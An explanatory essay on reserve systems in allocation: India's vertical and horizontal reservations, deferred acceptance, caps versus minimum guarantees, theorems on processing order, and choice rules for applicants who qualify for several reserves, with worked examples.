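# Group Reserves and Equal Treatment in Automated Selection Systems

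## How a selection system meets two legal duties

Governments allocate seats in public schools and universities, civil-service jobs, and some work visas without selling them. When there are more applicants than places, officials usually rank the applicants by exam score or lottery and fill the places in that order. Many governments also set aside some places for groups with a history of discrimination or disadvantage, which economists call a reserve system. Officials who run a reserve system have two legal duties. They must make room for the groups that the law names, and they must treat applicants as equals whatever group they belong to. When software does the selecting, someone has to write both duties as one exact procedure, and statutes rarely contain enough detail for that.

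### The two duties in India's Constitution

India is a convenient example because its constitution sets out both duties in a few short articles. Article 14, in the part on *Fundamental Rights*, prohibits the State from denying anyone equality before the law. Article 15(1) prohibits it from discriminating against a citizen "on grounds only of religion, race, caste, sex, place of birth". Article 16(1) requires equality of opportunity in public employment.

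The next clauses concern groups. Article 15(4), which Parliament added in 1951, allows special provision for "socially and educationally backward classes" and for the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. These are the official names for communities that long suffered caste exclusion and for tribal communities. Article 16(4) allows the State to reserve public posts for any backward class it considers underrepresented in its services.

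Strictly speaking, these clauses permit reservation and do not order it. Indian courts read them that way, though some legal scholars disagree. The order comes from elsewhere, for instance from the statute on admissions to centrally run universities and colleges. As the Supreme Court of India (2022) quoted it, that statute reserves fifteen per cent of the seats in each branch of study for the Scheduled Castes. (American lawyers approach the second duty through two tests of their own: disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which means a neutral practice that burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification.)

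India has a principle of equality, a permission to depart from it and a set of percentages, but, as Sönmez (2023) points out in *Minimalist Market Design*, its Constitution has no formula for combining them. Examining the parts of a selection system can help show what such a formula would have to contain.

### Eligibility, priority and choice

The system first checks which places each applicant may compete for. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) formally describes a reserve system as a list of labels, a number of places for each label, and a number of open places. A place under a label can go only to someone whom the authority has certified for that label. One applicant may hold several labels and prove each with different evidence. Two reserves are overlapping when the same person can qualify for both. The standard case is a woman with a disability, where both women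 and disabled people have reserved places.

An open place is one for which every applicant may compete, including members of the groups that have reserves. In India, the general category consists of applicants who belong to none of the castes, tribes and classes with reserved places. Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Reconciling Affirmative Action and Merit in India*, note that Indian websites, and even Supreme Court verdicts, often write "general" where they mean "open". A reader who takes this literally will wrongly conclude that open places belong to the general category. Membership in the general category also depends on what applicants report, because claiming a caste reserve is optional. A member of a Scheduled Caste who does not claim it counts as a general-category applicant and can win only an open place.

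The next element is the priority order, which ranks applicants. It may be based on an exam, a lottery, whether a sibling already attends the school, or distance from home. Theorists usually assume that the ranking has no ties, and authorities ensure this by imposing tie-breaking rules. India's Union Public Service Commission, for example, breaks ties by age and exam marks (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2021, *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary*).

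The remaining part is the choice rule, the exact procedure that picks the winners. It is a function *C* that takes any pool of applicants *A* and returns a selected group *C(A)* from that pool, no larger than the number of places. It must give an answer even for a pool with no disabled applicants, with three times as many women as men, or with a single candidate for ten reserved places. When there are reserves, nearly all the difficulty lies in this rule, which would otherwise just take the top of the list. Indian authorities also publish the kind of place each winner received, so Aygün and Turhan use an assignment rule, which selects the winners and pairs each with an open or reserved place.

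### Several schools at once: deferred acceptance

A single employer filling identical jobs needs nothing more, but a city with many schools must also account for applicants' preferences. The most common tool for this is deferred acceptance, an algorithm David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Applicants apply to schools in order of preference, moving to the next school after each rejection. Each school provisionally holds the best applicants it has seen so far and rejects the rest. Assignments become final when the rejections stop.

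In an example from Sönmez, Alp, Banu and Cora want places at schools X and Y, which have one place each. Alp and Cora prefer X to Y, and Banu prefers Y to X. School X ranks Banu first, then Cora, then Alp. School Y ranks Alp first, then Banu, then Cora.

| Round | New applications | X holds | Y holds | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alp and Cora to X, Banu to Y | Cora | Banu | Alp |
| 2 | Alp to Y | Cora | Alp | Banu |
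| 3 | Banu to X | Banu | Alp | Cora |
| 4 | Cora to Y | Banu | Alp | Cora |

Cora now has no schools left to apply to, and the algorithm stops with Banu at X and Alp at Y. Both have their second choice and would prefer to swap. The swap would leave Cora no worse off, since she has no place either way. But it would put Alp in school X, where Cora ranks above him, so she could fairly object.

That objection is called justified envy, a rejected applicant's valid complaint that a lower-ranked person took a place open to both. Michel Balinski and Sönmez proved in 1999 that, with at least two schools, three students and rankings that can differ between schools, no mechanism can always avoid justified envy and also always make every such harmless swap. Deferred acceptance avoids justified envy but can leave some of these swaps unmade. Every applicant does at least as well under it as under any other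 outcome free of justified envy.

Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof, meaning that no applicant can gain by submitting a false list. Many American cities used to run a different system, in which schools made each round's acceptances final, so a family rejected by its first choice could find its second choice already full. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment by Yan Chen and Sönmez in which, in one treatment, fewer than 14% of participants submitted their true preferences under the older system, against 72% under deferred acceptance. More than a quarter of participants in that treatment therefore misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance, even though they could not gain by doing so.

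Reserves enter the algorithm through the choice rule, which each school applies in every round to the applicants it holds and the new arrivals. Because the algorithm never reconsiders a rejected applicant, this works only if the rule has the substitutes property, meaning that an applicant rejected from one pool would still be rejected if another person joined it. Formally, if *j* is not in *C(A ∪ {j})*, then *j* is not in *C(A ∪ {i, j})*. Deferred acceptance stays strategy-proof if the rule also never selects fewer people from a larger pool. Some natural readings of the law lead to rules that violate one of these conditions.

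### Envy as a test of equal treatment

With reserves, a lower-ranked person will sometimes win a place while a higher-ranked person loses. The definition of justified envy can allow this in two cases. In the first, the place is open only to a group that the higher-ranked person does not belong to. In the second, the law promises a group a minimum number of places within a category. Under the definition that Sönmez and Yenmez use, the higher-ranked person's envy is then justified unless exchanging the two people would reduce the number of promised places that the group fills.

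Ruling out justified envy is probably the most workable way to turn the duty of equal treatment into a test, because people can check the result. Without reserves, an allocation is free of justified envy exactly when the authority can publish one cutoff score per school such that everyone admitted meets the cutoff and nobody who meets it would prefer that school to their own assignment. A rejected applicant needs only her own score and the list of cutoffs to check her result. However, the test takes the ranking as given, so it would not detect an unfair exam.

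### Three ways to favour a group

Lawmakers who want more members of a group to be selected can use at least three instruments, which everyday language does not clearly distinguish. A cap on the majority limits how many people from outside the group can be selected. A minimum guarantee ensures the group a certain number of places and counts every selected member towards that number, however they were selected. An over-and-above reserve does not count members who win open places by rank, so the reserved places go to members who would otherwise have missed out.

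A policy for filling ten places might be described in everyday speech as "setting aside three for women". In one scenario, many men and women apply, and the four highest-ranked women are 2nd, 5th, 6th and 9th overall. In another, only two women apply, ranked 2nd and 5th.

| Policy | Many women apply | Only two women apply |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of seven men | 6 men, 4 women | 7 men, 2 women, 1 place empty |
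| Minimum guarantee of three women | 6 men, 4 women | 8 men, 2 women |
| Over-and-above reserve of three | 4 men, 6 women | 5 men, 2 women, 3 places empty |

In the first pool, the cap and the guarantee change nothing because the top ten already includes four women. The over-and-above reserve gives the open places to the top seven applicants (four men and three women) and then adds three more women. In the second pool, the guarantee lets a man take the place that no woman can fill. The cap leaves that place empty, and the over-and-above reserve leaves three places empty unless another rule releases them.

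Caps can also hurt the minority students they are meant to help, which is a worse problem than waste. Che and colleagues retell an example by the economist Fuhito Kojima, with two majority students, one minority student, a school *a* with two places and a school *b* with one. Both majority students want *a* and the minority student wants *b*, so without any policy everyone gets their first choice. If school *a* caps majority students at one, it has to turn one away. That student applies to *b*, outranks the minority student there and takes the place. The minority student ends up at *a*, which she likes less, so the cap leaves both her and the rejected majority student worse off.

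Replacing the cap at *a* with a minimum guarantee of one minority place removes the damage, because no minority student applies to *a* and the school therefore admits both majority students. Hafalir and colleagues proved in 2013 that this holds generally under deferred acceptance. If every school replaces its cap with a guarantee of as many minority places as the cap had kept from the majority, no student ends up worse off. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) adds a second advantage, which concerns whether an authority could quietly depart from its announced rule. Guarantees do strictly better than caps when each student sees only her own result and those of some minority students, and equally well when students can see the whole assignment.

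The case against caps is strong, but guarantees can also harm members of the group they are meant to help. In another example from Hafalir and colleagues, a guaranteed place at one school sets off a chain of displacements that leaves one minority student worse off and the other unaffected. In their simulations, however, minority students did better on average with guarantees than with no policy.

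India's vertical reservations, for castes, tribes and certain other classes, are over-and-above reserves. Its horizontal reservations, for disabled people and, in several states, for women, are minimum guarantees. Most institutions apply these guarantees separately within each vertical category.

### What a percentage leaves open

A programmer who knows only that fifteen per cent of seats are reserved for the Scheduled Castes cannot yet write the choice rule for a college with 100 seats.

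Suppose a Scheduled Caste applicant has the tenth-highest score and so qualifies for both an open seat and a reserved one. As Sönmez observes, she has no reason to care which she gets. Other applicants do, because fifteen reserved seats remain for lower-scoring members of her group if she takes an open seat, but only fourteen if she takes a reserved one. In 1992, the Supreme Court of India ruled that for caste reserves, such an applicant takes the open seat. The question is harder when reserves overlap. Sönmez and Yenmez found that Indian law does not specify whether a disabled woman counts towards the guarantee for women, the guarantee for disabled people, or both.

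The percentage also doesn't specify the processing order, which is the sequence in which the college fills its open and reserved seats. Filling the reserved seats first tends to produce a minimum guarantee, while filling them last tends to produce an over-and-above reserve.

If no eligible applicant claims a reserved seat, the college could leave it empty, carry it forward to a later year, or open it to other applicants, which Indians call de-reservation. For public posts, Article 16(4B) of the Constitution of India allows unfilled reserved places to be carried forward without counting towards the later year's fifty per cent ceiling on reservation. A college that de-reserves seats also has to settle details such as whether they go to everyone or only to the general category, and at what stage of the selection. The loose use of "general" causes trouble here, because the Supreme Court ordered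 in 2011 that certain unfilled seats become "general category seats", and Aygün and Turhan have to argue that the judges meant open seats.

If neither the legislature nor a court answers these questions, whoever writes the software will answer them, possibly without noticing. Sönmez describes authorities that carefully set the reserved fraction but overlooked the rest.

Researchers have studied the consequences with several kinds of evidence. A theorem establishes what a precisely stated rule does for every possible pool of applicants, given its assumptions, but not whether a legislature intended that rule. Court rulings determine what one country's law requires, but their wording is often consistent with more than one procedure. Administrative records show what happened to real applicants, and where those applicants had no reason to misreport their preferences, researchers can rerun the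 selection on the same lists under a different rule. Experiments show how well people understand a reserve, though participants usually have less at stake than a school place or a job. Tests on machine-learned rankings measure what a reserve does when a model's scores replace exam marks, at least on the datasets tested.

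## Theorems on the order in which places are filled

A law that reserves two of four places for a group does not determine how many members of the group will get in. In an example with seven applicants, three (g1, g2 and g3) are outside the group, R, and four (r1 to r4) belong to it. An exam ranks them, from best to worst, as g1, r1, g2, g3, r2, r3, r4.

With no reserve, the top four candidates get the places, and only one of these candidates belongs to R. If the authority fills the reserved places first, r1 and r2 take them, and g1 and g2 take the open places. If it fills the open places first, g1 and r1 win them on rank, and r2 and r3 take the reserved places.

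| Procedure | Selected | Members of R |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | g1, r1, g2, g3 | 1 |
| Two reserved places, filled first | r1, r2, g1, g2 | 2 |
| Two reserved places, filled last | g1, r1, r2, r3 | 3 |
| Three reserved places, filled first | r1, r2, r3, g1 | 3 |

The last two rows contain the same four people. An authority that now fills reserved places first would therefore select the same people whether it raised the reserve from two to three or kept it at two and reversed the order.

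The difference between the orders is due to r1, who uses up a reserved place only when those places come first.

Let *q_r* be the number of reserved places and *q_u* the number of open ones, and assume that neither group runs out of applicants. Filling the reserved places first selects max(*q_r*, *t*) members of R, where *t* is the number of members among the top *q_r* + *q_u* applicants. Filling them last selects *q_r* + *m*, where *m* is the number of members among the top *q_u*. In the example, *t* and *m* are both 1, so filling the reserved places first selects two members of R and filling them last selects three.

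A reserve filled first therefore has no effect if the group would have won that many places anyway. If no member ranks among the top *q_u*, both orders give the group exactly its reserve. For example, if r1 had scored just below g2, both orders would select g1, g2, r1 and r2, while three reserved places filled first would still bring in three members. So reversing the order has the same effect as adding one reserved place on the original list, but has no effect on this one. The number of extra reserved places that matches the reversal depends on the scores, so nobody can know it before seeing them.

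### The highest and lowest possible numbers

Two open and two reserved places can come in six different sequences. In the example, five of them select two members of R, and only the sequence with both open places first selects three. An authority might also use a procedure that does not fill places in sequence at all. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025), in *Immigration Lottery Design*, a study of an American work visa, proved that no such procedure can go outside this range if it meets three conditions:

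- Only members of R receive reserved places.
- No member of R goes without a place while any place is empty, and no non-member goes without one while an open place is empty.
- Nobody without a place ranks above someone who holds an open place, and no member without a place ranks above a member who holds a reserved one.

The theorem assumes that the same ranking governs both kinds of place, and that at least *q_r* members and *q_u* non-members apply. Any rule that meets the conditions then selects every member of R who would get in if the reserved places were filled first, and no member who would miss out if they were filled last. It also selects every non-member who would get in if the reserved places were filled last, and no non-member who would miss out if they were filled first.

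The proof uses the third condition, which implies that every selected member of R outranks every rejected member. A rule that selects *k* members of R therefore selects the top *k*, so two rules can be compared by how many members of R each selects.

Start with the upper limit, and suppose that a rule selects more than *q_r* + *m* members. At most *q_r* of them hold reserved places, so more than *m* hold open places. Only *m* members rank among the top *q_u* applicants, so at least one member from below that line holds an open place. Members have also left too few open places for all the non-members above the line. One of those non-members has no place, while a lower-ranked person holds an open one, which breaks the third condition. In the example, a rule that selected all four members of R would have to give an open place to r2 or someone lower and reject g1. (If R has fewer than *q_r* +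 *m* applicants, filling the reserved places last selects them all, and no rule can do better.)

For the lower limit, suppose that a rule selects fewer members than filling the reserved places first would. Some member then has no place, so by the second condition every place is full and members hold all the reserved ones. Non-members therefore hold more open places than they would if the reserved places were filled first, so at least one non-member has a place only under the supposed rule. The lowest-ranked member who would be selected with the reserved places filled first would win an open place ahead of this non-member, and so ranks higher. Under the supposed rule, the non-member has an open place and that member has no place, which again breaks the third condition.

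An auditor could use this result without seeing the software. If the number of selected members falls outside the range, the procedure has broken at least one of the conditions. The theorem does not establish which point in the range is best, and Pathak and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers.

A legislature can settle the order in which places are filled by adding one more principle. Aygün and Turhan (2023), in *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India*, consider a requirement that if there are *n* open places, the *n* highest-ranked people must receive them. They combine it with fairness by rank within each group and a ban on leaving reserved places empty while eligible people want them. Only one rule satisfies all three principles, and it fills the open places first.

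### What the proofs take for granted

These results rely on a ranking that people trust. Suppose r1 deserved second place but an unfair exam put her below g2. The proof would still be valid, but both orders would select the same four people, and R would lose the extra member it should have gained from filling the open places first.

The places must also be identical, so that r1 doesn't care whether she gets an open or a reserved one. That is reasonable for visas, but would be less so for jobs if the reserved posts were all in a remote district, because r1 might then prefer an open post and have a complaint about receiving a reserved one.

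The authority has to know who belongs to R. In India, members may choose not to claim their status, but Aygün and Turhan prove that they cannot gain by hiding it when deferred acceptance uses the rule that fills open places first. A non-member could gain by using a false certificate, so somebody still has to check the certificates.

### A separate ranking for the reserved places

An authority can also change the outcome by using a second ranking for the reserved places. Suppose it keeps the exam for the open places but holds a lottery among the members of R for the reserved ones, and the lottery order is r3, r4, r1, r2. If it still fills the reserved places first, r3 and r4 take them, and g1 and r1 then win the open places. R gets three places instead of two.

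With a single ranking, filling the reserved places first removes the strongest members of R before the open competition begins. A separate lottery may leave some of them in that competition. Pathak and colleagues prove that adding a second ranking never reduces the number of members selected when the reserved places are filled first. When the reserved places are filled last, the second ranking can change which members get in but not how many. For any given pair of rankings, filling the reserved places first still selects the fewest members possible, and filling them last selects the most.

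Their formulas for random lotteries show roughly how large these effects are. For example, a lottery might have 100 places, 20 of them reserved, and 200 applicants, 60 of whom belong to R.

| Procedure | Expected members of R |
|---|---|
| No reserve | 30 |
| Reserved places first, one lottery | 30 |
| Reserved places first, separate lotteries | about 38 |
| Reserved places last, one lottery or two | 44 |

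The 20 reserved places have no effect in the second row, because the group's proportional share is already 30. The authority would have to reserve 44 places for the group to get 44 with one lottery and the reserved places filled first.

### Exchanging size for order

Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018) proved the general version of this exchange in *Reserve Design*, while investigating why a reserve for neighbourhood children in Boston had so little effect. In their model, members of R have first claim on reserved places, but a non-member can have one if no member is left. The theorem applies to any sequence of open and reserved places at one school. If the school turns an open place into a reserved one, or swaps a reserved place with the open place right after it, every member of R who got in before still gets in, and no non-member who was rejected before gets in.

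A larger reserve fairly obviously helps R. The swap helps because it can change who gets the two places. If the best remaining applicant when the school reaches them is a non-member, that person takes the open place and the best remaining member takes the reserved one, in either order. If the best remaining applicant is a member, the order can matter. If the reserved place comes first, this member takes it, and the open place goes to the next-best applicant of any kind. If the open place comes first, the member takes that, and the reserved place must go to another member if one is left. The swap therefore either changes nothing at these two places or replaces a non-member with a member. Later places can cancel that gain but cannot turn it into a loss.

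Dur and colleagues say that people often see the processing order as a minor technical detail. To their knowledge, it had never explicitly come up in debates on school choice policy before they raised it in Boston.

### A ranking for every place

*Matching with slot-specific priorities* (Kominers and Sönmez, 2016) presents a more general model in which each place has its own ranking of applicants and the institution fills its places in a fixed order. The top applicant in the first place's ranking gets that place and leaves the pool, the top remaining applicant in the second place's ranking gets the second, and so on. An open place uses the exam ranking. A reserved place ranks all members of R ahead of everyone else and uses the exam ranking within each group. If the reserve is exclusive, its ranking omits non-members. The model also covers caps on the majority.

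This model makes it easy to check that ordinary reserves have the substitutes property, which deferred acceptance needs. Suppose one person joins the pool. At the first place, either the newcomer loses and stays in the pool, or the newcomer wins and the previous winner stays in the pool instead. Either way, the pool for the next place is the old one plus at most one person, and the same holds at every later place. Anyone left over before is therefore still left over. Every place that was filled before is also still filled, so the rule never selects fewer people from a larger pool, which is the other condition for strategy-proofness.

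The argument fails if an applicant can be admitted on more than one set of terms. The US Army, for example, gives some cadets higher priority for certain places if they agree to serve extra years. An example from Kominers and Sönmez can be read this way, with two places. The first is open only to cadet *i*, and only with extra service. The second goes to *i* on normal terms or, failing that, to cadet *j*. If *i* offers only normal service, *i* takes the second place and *j* gets nothing. If *i* also offers extra service, *i* moves to the first place and *j* gets in. Cadet *j* therefore gains from an additional offer by a competitor, which violates the substitutes property.

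Kominers and Sönmez prove that a generalised form of deferred acceptance always produces a stable outcome in their model, meaning that nobody has a justified claim to a place they would prefer. They also prove that it is strategy-proof and that an applicant who moves up in the rankings never does worse as a result.

### When one school's reserve affects another

Under deferred acceptance, the results of Dur and colleagues still hold for the school that makes the change. Enlarging its reserve, or filling its reserved places later, never reduces the number of eligible students it admits, but the total number of eligible students admitted across all schools can fall.

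In one example, three schools have different eligible groups, as they would if each gave priority to its own neighbourhood. The first school turns an open place into a reserved one and admits one more eligible student. The student who loses that open place takes one at the second school from a student who is eligible for the reserve there. That student then takes the school's only reserved place, and the eligible student who held it has to leave. Another local student leaves the third school because a place opens up for her elsewhere. Before the change, four students attended schools where they were eligible for the reserve, and afterwards only three did.

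Dur and colleagues also found that if every school reserves places for the same group, changing one place can reduce the group's total by at most one. With just two schools, they found that the total cannot fall if each student is eligible at exactly one school, everyone ranks both schools and there are enough places for all. Under these conditions, the number of students who get their first choice does not change.

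### Caps that hurt every minority student

A count of the members of R is little evidence of whether they got the schools they wanted. In research on this question, members of R are usually called minority students and everyone else majority students.

In Kojima's example of a harmful cap, school *a* has two places but may admit only one majority student. Both majority students want to go there, and the one it rejects takes the only place at school *b* from the minority student.

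A different algorithm would not help. Suppose both schools rank the two majority students above the minority student. The higher-ranked majority student must get *a*, or she has a justified complaint. The cap keeps the other majority student out of *a*, so he must get *b* for the same reason. This leaves the minority student with a place at *a*. No other outcome is stable. Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, shows that in such markets the policy hurts every minority student under any stable mechanism. He finds the same flaw in top trading cycles, a mechanism in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools.

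Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, avoid this harm by replacing each cap with a minimum guarantee of matching size, which they call a minority reserve. They prove that no student loses from this change under deferred acceptance. The proof starts from a stable outcome under the caps. If a cap has kept some places empty, the schools offer them to students who want them, taking minority students first until the guarantee is full. Each student who moves is better off and may free a place for someone else. When the moves stop, the outcome is stable under the guarantees and no student is worse off than at the start. Deferred acceptance under the guarantees gives every student the best place she could have in any stable outcome, so each student does at least as well as in this one.

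By the next theorem, at least one minority student always does at least as well with the guarantee as with no policy at all. If every minority student did worse with the guarantee, they could each list only the school they would have attended without it. The assignments made without the policy would then be stable under the guarantee, because the minority students would have listed no other school and no majority student would have a new claim. Deferred acceptance would give all the minority students their old schools back, so they would all gain by misreporting together. This is impossible, because under deferred acceptance with guarantees no group of students can misreport in a way that makes every one of them better off.

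In simulations, Hafalir and colleagues found cases in which rigid caps left up to 25% of minority students and 55% of majority students worse off. With guarantees, about 50 minority students gained for every one who lost, on average, compared with no policy. The simulations used invented preferences and priorities, so these figures don't predict outcomes in any particular city. Liu (2021) proves in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* that caps and guarantees give the same outcome when the number of schools is large enough, so the choice between them may matter less in a big system.

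### The harm that guarantees can still do

The theorem protects only one minority student, and Hafalir and colleagues show how another can end up worse off. Schools A, B and C have one place each, and all rank majority student g first, minority student r1 second and minority student r2 third. Student g prefers A, then C, then B; r1 prefers C, then A, then B; and r2 prefers A, then B, then C. Without a policy, g gets A, r1 gets C and r2 gets B. Now A guarantees its place to a minority student.

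| Round | New applications | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g and r2 to A, r1 to C | A holds r2 and rejects g |
| 2 | g to C | C holds g and rejects r1 |
| 3 | r1 to A | A holds r1 and rejects r2 |
| 4 | r2 to B | B holds r2 |

Students g and r1 have both dropped from their first choice to their second, and r2 is at B as before, so the guarantee has helped nobody. Student r2 pushed g out of A and then lost her own place there.

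*Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice* (Pápai, 2023) describes a test from Kojima that rules out such cases. If strengthening a policy changes anything for minority students, at least one of them must gain. Deferred acceptance with guarantees fails this test in the example. According to Pápai, Battal Doğan's 2016 mechanism was the first to pass. It identifies minority students like r2, who use a guarantee to displace a majority student and later lose the place anyway. It then treats selected students of this kind as majority students and runs the algorithm again. In the example, A now keeps g, and everyone gets the school they had without the policy.

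The drawback of this repair is that a majority student now holds A's guaranteed place, although r2 prefers A to B. She could complain that this breaks the announced policy, but enforcing the policy would not have got her into A. Pápai also reports that no earlier mechanism avoids waste, respects the guarantee and passes Kojima's test all at once. She and Muntasir Chaudhury have proposed one that does, by combining immediate and deferred acceptance.

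An authority can also avoid the harm by making the guarantees large enough. Hafalir and colleagues prove that no minority student loses if every school guarantees at least as many places as minority students would have won there without the policy. In the example, B and C would each have admitted one minority student, but only A had a guarantee. If all three schools guarantee their single place, r2 gets A and r1 keeps C, which are their first choices, and g gets B, his last choice.

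The authority must estimate these numbers before it knows the applicants' preferences. Hafalir and colleagues recommend using data from past years. If the authority instead ran the algorithm once without guarantees and used the result to set the numbers, applicants might gain by misreporting their preferences in that first run.

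## Theorems on people who qualify for several reserves

A woman from a Scheduled Caste can qualify for both a vertical reservation and the guarantee for women, and a disabled woman can qualify for two guarantees. A choice rule has to specify which places such people compete for and which guarantees they count towards.

### A woman from a reserved category

*Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations* (Sönmez and Yenmez, 2022) gives an example with five applicants for three places. Two places are open, and one of these must go to a woman if any woman applies. The third place is for members of category c, which stands for any group with a vertical reservation. From best to worst, the applicants are general man 1, general man 2, c man, c woman and general woman, where "general" means a member of the general category.

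India's Supreme Court laid down a procedure for such cases in 1995 and abandoned it in December 2020. Under it, officials first filled the open places by rank. If those selected included too few women, officials replaced the lowest-ranked men with women from further down the list, but only women from the general category. They then filled c's places from the remaining members of c, making similar replacements if c had its own guarantee for women.

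Sönmez and Yenmez proposed an alternative, the two-step minimum guarantee rule, which differs only in letting women from every category fill the open places guaranteed to women.

| Step | 1995 procedure | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the open places by rank | General man 1, general man 2 | General man 1, general man 2 |
| Replace general man 2 with a woman | General woman | c woman |
| Fill c's place by rank | c man | c man |

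Under the 1995 procedure, the c woman loses to the general woman, whom she outranks. Either of them would satisfy the guarantee for women, so the guarantee is no reason to choose the lower-ranked woman, and the c woman's envy is justified. General man 2 also outranks the winning woman and loses under both procedures, but his envy isn't justified, because if he took her place, no woman would hold an open place.

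The 1995 procedure also penalised the c woman for declaring her category. If she had not declared it, she would have counted as the highest-ranked woman in the general category and won the open place. But Sönmez and Yenmez point out that officials can often infer caste from a surname or a diploma, so a dishonest official could still exclude her. Under the two-step rule, an applicant never loses a place by declaring a category or a trait such as a disability.

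Every general-category applicant who wins under the two-step rule would also have won under the 1995 procedure, so the reform cannot help anyone in that category. If each reserved category has enough applicants to fill its own places and all the open ones, the reform never reduces the total number of winners from these categories, but one category can lose a place while another gains one.

### Four axioms and the only rule that meets them

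Sönmez and Yenmez translated the Supreme Court's rulings into four axioms. They apply within each vertical category, and the open places count as one such category. The axioms use a number *n*, which measures how many guaranteed places a selected group fills. If *q_t* places are guaranteed to people with trait *t*, and nobody has more than one trait, then

*n* = the sum over all traits *t* of min(number of selected people with trait *t*, *q_t*).

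- **No waste.** No place stays empty while an unselected applicant is eligible for it.
- **Maximal accommodation of horizontal reservations.** Adding an unselected, eligible applicant to the people selected for a category would not raise *n* there.
- **No justified envy.** A lower-ranked person may win a place over an unselected applicant who is eligible for it only if exchanging the two would lower *n*.
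- **Compliance with vertical reservations.** A member of c may take one of c's places only if the open places are full and she has no claim to one. She has a claim if she could replace a lower-ranked winner without lowering *n*, or if adding her to the open winners would raise *n*.

The last condition reflects the 2020 ruling. The judges held that a woman from c who wins an open place through the guarantee for women has won it on merit, so she does not take one of the places reserved for c.

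If each person has at most one trait, the two-step rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. Suppose there are *q* open places, *k* of them guaranteed to women, and plenty of men and women apply. Swapping one woman for another, or one man for another, cannot change *n*. A rule that satisfies the axioms must therefore select the highest-ranked women and the highest-ranked men, which leaves only the number of women to determine.

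Let *w* be the number of women among the top *q* applicants. Maximal accommodation requires at least *k* women. If the authority selected fewer than *w* women, it would reject a woman in the top *q* and admit a man outside it, even though swapping them would not lower *n*. If it selected more women than both *k* and *w*, it would admit a woman outside the top *q* and reject a man in it, even though swapping them would still leave at least *k* women. The number of women selected must therefore be the larger of *k* and *w*.

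Some of these comparisons involve members of c who already hold one of c's places. The axiom on justified envy applies only to people with no place at all, so the argument also requires compliance with vertical reservations. Once the open winners are settled, the same reasoning determines who gets c's places.

In the example with five applicants, dropping any one of three axioms would allow a different result.

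| Open places | c's place | Axiom broken |
|---|---|---|
| General man 1, c woman | c man | None |
| General man 1, general woman | c man | No justified envy |
| General man 1, general man 2 | c man | Maximal accommodation |
| General man 1, c woman | Empty | No waste |

If the c woman has the top score instead, an authority could give her the place reserved for c and give the open places to general man 1 and the general woman. This would satisfy the other three axioms but violate compliance with vertical reservations, and the c man would lose the place that the two-step rule gives him.

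The Supreme Court endorsed the two-step rule in 2020 but did not order anyone to use it. According to Sönmez and Yenmez, the theorem means the Court in effect required it wherever nobody has more than one trait, because no other rule meets all the requirements in the Court's rulings.

### Counting one person towards two guarantees

The theorem does not cover a disabled woman when both women and disabled people have guarantees, and Indian law does not settle whether she counts towards one guarantee or both. Sönmez and Yenmez found no Indian authority whose rules clearly counted people towards several guarantees. Aygün and Turhan (2026), in *Affirmative Action in India with Hierarchical Reservations*, report that authorities have used both methods and that the state of Odisha requires counting each person towards every guarantee they qualify for.

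Counting her towards both can make another person's admission depend on hers. Suppose employer X has two posts and guarantees one to a woman and one to a disabled person. Four people apply, from best to worst:

1. Arun, a man without a disability
2. Devi, a disabled woman
3. Bina, a woman without a disability
4. Chand, a disabled man

Devi meets both guarantees by herself, so X hires her and can give the other post to Arun. If Devi doesn't apply, X needs Bina to meet one guarantee and Chand to meet the other. Arun, who has the top score, then gets no post. He can be hired only if Devi also applies, which violates the substitutes property that deferred acceptance needs.

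With a second employer, there may be no stable outcome. Suppose employer Y has one post and no guarantees, and ranks Arun above Devi. Devi prefers Y to X, Arun prefers X to Y, and Bina and Chand want to work only at X. If Devi works at Y, X hires Bina and Chand, so Arun takes Y's post from Devi. Devi then applies to X, and hiring her lets X hire Arun as well, so he leaves Y. Devi returns to the vacant post at Y. X again needs Bina and Chand, so Arun loses his post and the cycle starts over. Aygün and Turhan check all the other assignments and find that none is stable.

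They prove that examples like this exist whenever two groups overlap, neither contains the other, and some applicant belongs to neither. A market with such groups can still have a stable outcome, depending on the numbers of places and on who applies. Counting people towards every guarantee also makes it computationally hard, in general, to work out which groups of applicants an authority may select.

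### Counting each person once

Sönmez and Yenmez recommend counting each person towards only one guarantee, partly because counting a person towards more than one creates technical problems. They also observe that many Indian authorities announce a number of places for each pair of category and trait, and they take this to imply that each person fills one such place.

The authority then has to decide which guarantee the disabled woman should count towards. Handling the guarantees in a fixed order, for example women first and disabled people second, is an obvious method that can go wrong in two ways.

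Suppose there are two places, one guaranteed to a woman and one to a disabled person. The applicants, from highest to lowest ranked, are a disabled woman, a man without a disability, and a woman without a disability. If the authority fills the women's place first, it goes to the disabled woman. No other disabled person has applied, so the man gets the second place. But the authority could have met both guarantees by counting the disabled woman as disabled and admitting the other woman.

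If there is a third place, and a disabled man joins the bottom of the ranking, the disabled woman again fills the guarantee for women, the disabled man fills the one for disabled people, and the man without a disability gets the last place. The woman without a disability is rejected, even though she outranks the disabled man and admitting her instead of him would still have met both guarantees. Handling the guarantee for disabled people first would solve the problem in both cases, but would cause it in the same examples with the roles of the two groups swapped.

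Sönmez and Yenmez avoid choosing a sequence by treating the question as a bipartite matching problem. Applicants are on one side of a diagram and guaranteed places are on the other, and a line connects a person to a place whenever the person has the trait that the place requires. A matching is a set of these lines in which no person or place appears twice. The number *n* for a group of people is now the size of the largest matching its members can form, which standard algorithms find quickly.

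Their *meritorious horizontal choice rule* uses this number in two steps:

1. Select the highest-ranked person who would raise *n*, given the people already selected. Repeat until nobody can raise it.
2. Fill the remaining places by rank.

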